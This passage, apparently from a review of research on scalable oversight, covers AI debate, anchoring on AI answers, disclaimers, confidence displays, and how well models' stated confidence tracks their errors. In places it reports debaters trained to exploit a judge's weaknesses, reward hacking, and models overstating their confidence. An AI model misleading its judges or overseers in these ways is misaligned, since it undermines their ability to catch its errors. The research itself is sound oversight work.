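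These debates were short, though, and were about stories of a few thousand words. They provide little evidence about arguments over a large program or a scientific theory, and the debaters had not been trained to confuse a judge.

One reply to the objection is to tie arguments to evidence the judge can trust. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not present verified quotations, because the dishonest side could invent its own version of the story. Accuracy was highest when debaters could present only quotations. This works when there is a source to quote. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates in other fields would need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations or experimental data.

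Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a theoretical reply in 2025, called prover–estimator debate. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other states how probable each one is. If the second AI is the honest side, it can thus express doubt about an argument without having to find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that their analysis concerns the conditions under which such debates remain sound. The analysis does not show that real arguments meet those conditions or that people can judge the smaller claims.

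*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by the human checker, whereas other proofs of this kind often treat human judgment as a reliable last step. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application must supply both rates.

Debaters can also mislead judges by appealing to common biases, even without tangled reasoning. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined written explanations from 196 judgments in which one debater used a biased argument. Judges sided with that debater 121 times (62%). Some kinds of reasoning were associated with higher accuracy, but none protected judges from the biased argument.

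Stronger AI could make AI outputs harder or easier to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. It also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, debate succeeded most often, but all four games succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

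Training may be the hardest test of debate, because it gives debaters many chances to discover what fools the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 results with AI judges. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on math problems, which raised accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns high ratings without doing the task properly. They found that training with debate led to less of it than ordinary training on AI feedback.

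## Having overseers judge before they see the AI's answer

In a debate, an opponent gives overseers an answer that conflicts with the AI's. Overseers can also form their own answer to compare with the AI's, by judging the question before they see the output. A manager who has read a contract and written down "we are bound for 24 months" will notice when the AI's summary mentions only 30 days' notice. If the manager reads the summary first, they may look for the notice clause in the contract, find it, and stop checking before they see the 24-month commitment.

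An overseer who sees the AI's answer first may anchor to it, starting from that answer instead of working out their own. Many public systems work in this order. In Catalonia, prison officials see a computer rating of an inmate's risk of reoffending and then confirm or change it. They disagree with 3.2% of the ratings, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), although only about two in ten of the inmates rated high-risk go on to reoffend. Anchoring may not be the only reason they disagree so rarely, since they don't see that reoffending rate when they use the system.

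Designers can hold the answer back in several ways:

- **Committing first:** the overseer records an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise.
- **Forced delay:** the AI's answer appears after a fixed wait. The overseer may form a view in the meantime, but nothing obliges them to.
- **Request:** the AI's answer appears only if the overseer asks for it. This is also meant to avoid the resistance that unsolicited advice can provoke.
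- **Blinding:** the overseer doesn't learn the AI's answer until their own judgment is final, if at all.

### The meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the founding experiment on the first three designs. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten, so a guesser would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

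A simulated AI suggested answers and was right on 75% of the questions. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. One group worked without AI. Two groups had ordinary AI help and saw the suggestion and an explanation from the start, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. The three forcing designs delayed the same suggestion and explanation, one until the participant had answered, one until a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image had ended, and one until the participant clicked a button.

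The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed data from 199 of them. They excluded 49 who kept removing ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper doesn't cover. Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block.

| | No AI | Ordinary AI help | Forcing designs |
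|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced over-reliance on it for the first choice from 64% to 48%, and people removed the right ingredient more than three times as often. They still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, and forcing made up less than half of the drop in performance caused by the AI's mistakes. Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence here that committing to an answer first works better than a pause.

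If people did better on wrong suggestions but no better overall, they must have done worse on right ones. The paper gives no separate averages for right suggestions, but they can be calculated from the table because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. When the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary help and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on wrong suggestions and lowered it by 5 on right ones, which would break even if about 21% of suggestions were wrong. For both choices together, the break-even point is nearer 45%. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that the same designs would have lowered accuracy with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

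The experiment measured participants' general trust in the AI but not how sure they were of each answer. It therefore provides evidence about over-reliance but little direct evidence about overconfidence.

### Dislike, and who benefited

Participants handled wrong AI suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues present this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how willingly people use it. But the differences in trust and willingness were small and not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI was 3.91 with ordinary help and 3.72 with forcing, and average willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex but no more difficult to work with, and they liked working without AI least of all.

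The dislike came mainly from people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort. The researchers split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire. Forcing lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 in the upper half, while it stayed at 3.93 in the lower half.

The upper half also seemed to benefit more, and Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, where the rise was not significant. But both halves became much better at removing the right ingredient, rising from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. The evidence for unequal benefits is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the groups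 don't really differ.

Overseers doing paid work can't just stop using a system that annoys them, but they can click through its steps without thinking. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate more friction than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems even when the extra effort improves their decisions.

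### Later experiments

Later experiments on cognitive forcing have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) held back part of the AI's explanation instead of its answer. In their experiments, 264 people received suggestions for the shortest path through a network, and 210 received suggestions for correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check the answers to both tasks once they see the working, so withholding some of it probably removed useful help.

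Other findings are less encouraging. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several kinds of decision support, people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Designs that push people to consider their own decision before they rely on an LLM may even make automation bias worse, according to *Who Does What?* (2026), which cites work by Ashktorab and colleagues. The effect probably also depends on what a design asks people to do. Of the prompts that Ghosh and colleagues tested on AI plans, the one about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most.

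The variation may arise partly because a first answer protects people only if they believe it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a reasoning problem, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. The researchers analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the two answers differed. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. If that rate holds along the whole scale, the odds of switching are about a ninth as high for someone at 5 as for someone at 1, since $0.58^4\approx0.11$. The analysis was exploratory and small, but it suggests that committing first makes confident people hold on to wrong answers as well as right ones.

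People also tend to discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. In an experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw the prediction of a program they knew was 68% accurate. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. Relying on the program so little avoids some of its errors but also misses some of its correct predictions.

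### Right judgments that people gave up

Agudo and colleagues tested whether the order of judgment matters. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also rated each defendant, and in the last case its rating contradicted the testimony. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, then gave their own judgment.

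In the case the AI got wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing its rating were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating. When both groups then confirmed or changed their judgments, 43% of the first group and 34% of the second were correct, which was not a significant difference.

Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended with the AI's wrong verdict. Another 32 ended with the right one, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". They had noticed that their verdict conflicted with the AI's, but could not tell from this which was wrong. Such a conflict can lower people's confidence in their own right answer as well as in the AI's wrong one.

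The second experiment used 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimony, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. People who had not yet seen the AI's rating again judged more accurately than those who had. When the testimony pointed to innocence, for instance, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 among people who had seen the wrong rating. But once both groups had seen the AI's rating, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

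When the AI was right, seeing its rating first helped people considerably in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should make the decision and the AI should give a second opinion that warns of possible errors. A third party, such as an auditor or a committee, would settle disagreements between them. This would preserve the person's first judgment, which in their experiments was the most accurate one people gave when the AI was wrong.

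### When the first answer is a guess

A recorded first judgment is useful only if the overseer knows something about the question. Suppose an AI correctly answers 90% of questions with two possible answers, and its errors are independent of the overseer's.

| Overseer's accuracy alone | Disagrees with the AI | AI wrong when they disagree | AI wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of questions | 10% | 10% |
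| 60% | 42% | 14% | 7% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 3% |

An overseer who guesses will disagree with the AI on half the questions, but the AI is no more likely to be wrong on those than on the rest. A third party who reviewed the disputed outputs would do no better than reviewing a random half. If the overseer is right 80% of the time, the third party would review about a quarter of the outputs and find four-fifths of the AI's errors.

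Most participants in oversight experiments have been close to the top row. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people did only slightly better than chance before they consulted the model, and they moved towards its wrong guesses despite having recorded their own answers. The same happened in their second study, where people could research the questions online, and among Ren's students with ChatGPT. Giving up a guess is sensible when the model is usually right, so recording one does little to prevent deference.

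### Keeping the overseer blind

Knowing what the police suspect can similarly influence how forensic examiners read the evidence. One remedy is sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies and records the evidence before receiving information that could bias them. *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) recommends an expanded version for psychiatric assessments, arguing that experts can't remove their biases just by being aware of them.

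Full blinding removes anchoring but also the AI's help. In the meal experiment, people without AI did best in the cases where the AI was wrong, but worst overall. Recchia and colleagues' second study included ten people who worked with web search alone. They averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as people who saw the model's answers, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Blinding might therefore suit skilled overseers and harm weak ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

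As a compromise, a system can show its explanation but withhold its recommendation. Bo and colleagues tested a version of this with LLM advice. People with a high need for cognition also benefit more from such designs, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. But *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that the explanation still covers only the option the machine chose. Readers can often work out the recommendation from that explanation.

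Overseers may be able to guess the answer even without an explanation. Recchia and colleagues propose that overseers who believe they know what the model would claim are biased towards that claim before any oversight method begins, which they call an *implicit consultancy effect*. Their example is an overseer deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human values. Hiding the claim would achieve little, because the overseer can guess it. The overseer may also assume the model is competent, since someone is paying to have it evaluated, and may work for an organisation that hopes for a favourable result.

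A guess about the model's answer provides no new evidence, but an overseer can easily treat it as if it did. Suppose an overseer is 70% sure of answer A on a question with two options, and knows that the model is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of their own. If the model really chose A, the overseer's confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1}\approx0.95$$

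If the AI chose B, the overseer's confidence in A should fall from 70% to about 21%. Until the overseer learns which answer the AI chose, their confidence should stay at 70%, because the possible changes average out. An overseer who assumes that such a capable model must agree with them would be 95% sure of A without any new evidence.

The implicit consultancy effect is still a hypothesis, because Recchia and colleagues showed people the model's answers in their experiments and did not test what happens when people only guess them. They recommend that researchers test oversight methods on judges who already have a belief about the model's answer. They argue that a debate judge should ideally have no initial opinion and not know which side the model favours. A designer can leave the model's preferred answer unlabelled, but this would do little to hide it from a judge who finds one answer far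 more plausible and assumes that the model does too.

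## Warnings and displayed uncertainty

Overseers need some knowledge of their own to benefit from judging a question before they see the AI's answer. An AI system can also prompt doubt by attaching a warning or a sign of uncertainty to its output. This requires less from overseers and could direct their attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong, but only if the signal differs between right and wrong outputs.

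Designers commonly use four signals. The examples below concern the AI summary that says either party may end a rental contract with 30 days' notice.

| Signal | Example | Where it comes from | What the overseer must work out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | Nothing in the output, since it is always the same | Which outputs to check, and how | People ignore it or doubt everything equally |
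| Confidence score | "85% confident" | Word probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or a number the model states | Whether answers with this score are right 85% of the time, and whether that is enough to approve | The score is too high, or is much the same for right and wrong outputs |
| Hedged wording | "I think either party may…" | The model's habits of writing, unless designers convert a score into words | How probable "I think" means | The model sounds sure when its answer is doubtful |
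| Highlighting | "30" in red | The probability of each word as the model wrote it | Whether an improbable word makes the sentence doubtful | It marks unusual wording and misses false claims |

### What the probability of a word measures

An LLM writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Highlighting marks low-probability tokens, and many confidence scores also use these probabilities. But the probabilities depend on how the model might phrase a claim as well as on whether the claim is true.

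Suppose that in the contract summary, the model gives "end" a probability of 40%, "terminate" 35% and "cancel" 25%. Each word has a fairly low probability, but all three make the same claim. The model then gives "30" a probability of 98%, because the termination clause contains that number. The summary is still wrong, because another clause sets a minimum rental period of 24 months. Highlighting low-probability words would mark the verb but not the misleading number.

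Once a model has written a wrong answer, words that support it become more probable because they fit the text so far. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one reason LLMs' explanations sound more confident than the models' own probabilities would justify. They also suggest that training on human preferences contributes, since people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations.

Researchers can get closer to the probability of a claim by asking the model a question that it can answer with a single token. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For questions with short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of the two words:

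$$c=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true})+P(\text{false})}$$

Different phrasings no longer split the probability, so $c$ can serve as the model's confidence in the claim. But a model can give a high probability to "true" and be wrong. An overseer can read 0.8 as "right 80% of the time" only after someone has compared these numbers with the model's actual accuracy.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer that appears on every output can't show which ones are wrong. At best, it reminds people to check, and they must decide for themselves where to look.

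Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a prominent warning on 186 medical students. For each of three cases written to fit two diagnoses, the students chose one diagnosis, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

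The researchers suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The result is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubling them. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the experiment couldn't test whether the warning helped students reject wrong advice in particular.

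Developers may also have a commercial reason to leave disclaimers out. The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, says that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so increases use.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

Bo and colleagues compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 people, excluding three who failed attention checks. Each person answered two difficult logical-reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers arranged for the advice on the reasoning questions to be right half the time. For the jars, the advice ranged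 from far too low to far too high.

One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group also saw a fixed reminder to verify the information. A third group saw uncertain words highlighted in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in light pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%. For the fourth group, the advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation for the jars.

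The table covers the reasoning questions on which people's initial answers differed from the advice. Its last column is the appropriate reliance ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second.

| Reasoning questions | Followed helpful advice | Followed harmful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
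| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. People who saw it followed less harmful advice and slightly more helpful advice, whereas general doubt would have reduced both. The disclaimer was always the same, so any gain must have come from what people did after reading it. It may have prompted them to reread the argument, which would help on a logic question because the reader can check the reasoning directly.

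Highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced how often people followed harmful advice. People also followed helpful advice less often, though that drop was not significant, and the ratio between the two did not improve significantly. If the estimates are taken at face value, highlighting cut the following of harmful advice by 18 percentage points and of helpful advice by 14, so it would raise accuracy only if more than 44% of the advice that people disagreed with were harmful. For withholding the answer, that threshold is about 30%.

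The result for the disclaimer needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It comes from two questions, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. They compared the ratio with that of plain advice twelve times, three times for the reasoning questions and nine times for the jars. If no intervention had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

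$$1-0.95^{12}\approx0.46$$

The tests were not fully independent, so this figure is only a guide. No intervention made a significant difference to final accuracy. People answered 36% of the reasoning questions correctly before the advice and 46% afterwards. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62%.

For the jars, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

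$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a $w$ of 0.5. No intervention significantly improved the ratio, whether the researchers counted any movement as following the advice, only movement of more than half the distance, or only near-complete adoption. When any movement counted, people who saw plain advice followed 91% of the helpful advice and 85% of the harmful advice. Withholding the final figure lowered these rates to 67% and 57%. When only near-complete adoption counted, highlighting lowered the rate from 47% to 30% for helpful advice and from 32% to 23% for harmful advice. Both interventions seem to have made people more doubtful of the advice in general.

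Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the reasoning questions, their confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the advice than when they chose correctly. Within individual groups, this difference was significant only for people shown highlighting, which was meant to indicate what to doubt. Among people who switched to the LLM's answer, only those who saw the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence from harmful advice than from helpful advice. On the jar task, only the group with the withheld answer gained significantly more confidence after correct choices than after wrong ones.

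People spent longest when the answer was withheld, but they chose best with the disclaimer, which added hardly any time. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer, so its benefit, which was measured over four questions, may not last.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

LLM answers often sound confident regardless of the probabilities the model assigns to them. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people would judge answers more accurately if the wording reflected those probabilities. Across two experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

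In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not measurably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers, with a calibration error of 0.289 compared with 0.292 for the others.

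In the second experiment, 179 people read model-written answers in nine styles, each combining a confidence level (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants were much less confident in answers worded as "not sure". Longer explanations raised their confidence but not their AUC, which was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

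The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence, so it could express certainty about an answer to which the model gave a low probability. The researchers simulated a better system afterwards by keeping only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. In these ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment, though usually still worse calibrated than the models' probabilities. The university's summary, UC Irvine (2025), describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence, but no participant used a system that worked this way. With such a system, people might rely more on the wording after seeing that it was informative, or less after a confidently worded answer turned out to be wrong.

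Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. It helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them. This matters less for overseers, who can reject a doubtful output or pass it to an expert without knowing the right answer.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it give false reasons for doubt. Asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to express low confidence, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. An overseer might take this for a real objection. A plain "I am not sure" would express the same uncertainty without a false reason.

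### Confidence that points the wrong way

A confidence score also needs to be low when the AI is wrong, because people follow it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with help from a simulated AI. People answered first, saw the AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had averaged about 26% correct.

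On eight puzzles, which the researchers call calibrated, the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven miscalibrated puzzles, it showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five had a medium-confidence label. From first to final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

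The misleading labels led people to give up right answers and keep wrong ones more often. When people had the right answer and the AI disagreed, roughly one in eight gave it up on the calibrated puzzles, compared with about a third on the miscalibrated ones. When people had the wrong answer and the AI was right, a little over a third kept their answer on the calibrated puzzles, compared with more than four-fifths on the miscalibrated ones. These shares are approximate, converted from the odds the paper reports.

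Everyone in the experiment used the same AI, and the researchers sorted its answers by whether the confidence label happened to fit, so the experiment does not compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. A well-calibrated AI that is right on 90% of its high-confidence answers would still be wrong on 10% of them, and Fregosi and colleagues would class those as miscalibrated. The two sets of answers also came from different puzzles, shown in a fixed order. The results show that people act on confidence labels, so a label helps or harms them depending on how often it is low when the AI is wrong. People also rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence, so user ratings could encourage designers to overstate the AI's confidence.

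Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing whole systems in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants identified the city in a photograph from three choices, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They were split into three groups of 42, and the AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

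| AI's average stated confidence | Gain in accuracy from advice | People who recognised whether it matched the AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (about right) | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% |

People followed more wrong advice when the AI overstated its confidence and rejected more right advice when it understated it. Few noticed that the AI's stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 other people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and gave them feedback on its accuracy during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the mismatch. With the overconfident AI, they followed wrong advice less often than people without this help but rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy improved by about the same amount, 8.0 points. Telling people that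 an AI is overconfident seems mostly to have made them doubt it in general, because it didn't help them tell which of its high-confidence answers were wrong.

### When overstated confidence helped

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. Participants chose between two options in four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, identifying the city in a photograph, judging whether an online comment was sarcastic, and estimating a person's income level. The "AI" advice was the average judgment of earlier participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

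In the first set of data, people changed their response after only about half of the advice, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. Vodrahalli and colleagues built a statistical model of how people responded to advice, then used it to find the increase in displayed confidence that should lead to the best decisions. If $c$ is the original confidence in the recommended option and $c'$ the displayed confidence, the change has the form

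$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\alpha\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+\beta$$

For example, with $\alpha=\beta=1$, an answer with 60% confidence would be shown as 80% confident, and one with 90% as 96%. The researchers then showed either the original or the raised confidence to new participants, 50 for each task. Raising the confidence improved accuracy in nearly all tasks, especially the two where the advice was best. In a repeat with British participants, it increased accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

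This seems to contradict Fregosi and colleagues, but the two experiments changed different properties of the AI's confidence. The formula worsens calibration, but it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence and so leaves discrimination unchanged. The misleading labels in the puzzle experiment reversed that order, giving wrong answers high confidence and right answers low confidence. The accuracy of the advice can't explain the difference, because the AI was better than unaided people in both experiments.

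Raising the AI's displayed confidence scores without changing their order makes people follow the AI more often overall, which helps if the AI is usually right when the two disagree. People alone were right on 64% of the paintings and the AI on 90%. If their errors had been independent, the AI would have been right in 84% of disagreements. For sarcasm, where people were right 73% of the time and the AI 78%, the same assumption gives only 57%, so following the AI more often would have brought little benefit. Li and colleagues' AI was less accurate than any of these, which may be why overstating its confidence did more harm than good.

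Overstating an AI's confidence therefore helps people who trust a good AI too little. An overseer who approves nearly everything already trusts the AI too much, and higher scores would make that worse. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that people's average confidence rose, with confidence in right answers counted as positive and confidence in wrong answers as negative. This average can rise even if people also become surer of their wrong answers. The researchers did not test experts or how people adapt over time, and they acknowledge that the method misleads users and is not ready for practical use.

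Understating an AI's confidence to make overseers more careful would not change how its answers rank by confidence, and in Li and colleagues' experiment it led people to reject correct advice.

### Whether models' confidence tracks their errors

Scores, hedged wording and highlighting can calibrate overseers' doubt only if the model expresses less confidence when it is wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how well language models assess themselves, describes their overconfidence as well documented. It also reports that leading models mostly fail to express their internal uncertainty accurately in words or numbers. One study it cites found that models struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they have done, a problem the study did not find in people.

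Models of 2026 vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering AI agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on ordinary questions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Its scores also varied more than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

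GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would have been of little use to an overseer even after a correction for overconfidence, because they were nearly all the same. The audit gives these figures for questions with buried evidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 118 | 96 | 22 |
| 80–89% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 60–79% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An overseer who checked only the five answers below 90% would have found four errors and missed 22. Calculated from the three ranges alone, the AUC is about 0.57, close to chance. Small differences within the top range could make the true figure higher or lower.

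*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that no model was well calibrated overall in a test of mathematical reasoning. The closest were Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2, each with an average calibration error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.13. Overseers who approve only the highest-confidence answers depend on calibration at the top confidence level, where the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. An overseer could have relied on GPT-5.2's highest rating in this test, even though its other ratings were less accurate. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had a calibration error of 0.27, so better reasoning did not guarantee better calibration.

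Models can also predict, to some extent, whether they will solve problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. It gave a probability of success for each, then attempted the 87 that remained after the researchers checked the list. Its probabilities distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of 0.714. That is a useful signal, but no better than that of Yona and colleagues' simulated model, which had to discard about half its right answers to avoid most of its errors.

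How informative the score is depends partly on how the developer obtains it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 75% of models' scores on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on just three values. Asking for a score from 0 to 20 instead made the scores more informative. Rewarding models during training for accurate self-assessment also helped them express their uncertainty. Longer reasoning may make self-assessments less accurate, as it did in another study that Liu and colleagues cite, even though it improved the models' answers to number puzzles. A score that is reliable for one model and task may therefore be misleading for another, so developers need to test it again on the kind of output that the overseer will judge.

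## Helping overseers check the output

A low confidence score can show overseers which output to doubt, but not what is wrong with it. To find that out, they need time, sources or someone to ask. The model itself is often the easiest to ask, and an early experiment suggested that asking it works well.

### Questioning the model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while talking to a chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, a test about long stories, with a five-minute limit that left no time to read the whole story. On both tests, people with the chatbot were more accurate than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that techniques such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

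Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the factual questions, longer conversations ended in right answers less often, the opposite of what one might expect if questioning exposed the model's errors. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. On the story questions, conversation length made no significant difference.

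Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People who did this could beat the model without spotting a flaw in its reasoning. But the evidence is indirect, because people also talk longer about harder questions, so long conversations may be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helps. This strategy also cannot explain the gain on the story questions, which people could not have answered from prior knowledge.

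The benefit of the strategy shrinks as models improve. Suppose people think they know the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and are right on a fraction $h$ of those, while the model is right on a fraction $m$ of the same questions. If they copy the model on everything else, their advantage over the model alone is

$$k(h-m)$$

Suppose people answer the 30% of questions they think they know, get 95% of those right, and accept the model's answer on the rest. If the model is 60% accurate on both groups of questions, they beat it by 10.5 percentage points overall. Their advantage falls to 1.5 points if the model is 90% accurate, and at 98% they do slightly worse than the model. This strategy also catches none of the model's errors on the other 70% of questions, where people most need a way to check. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with two arguments, few people knew the answers beforehand,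 and people with a chatbot were less accurate than the model alone.

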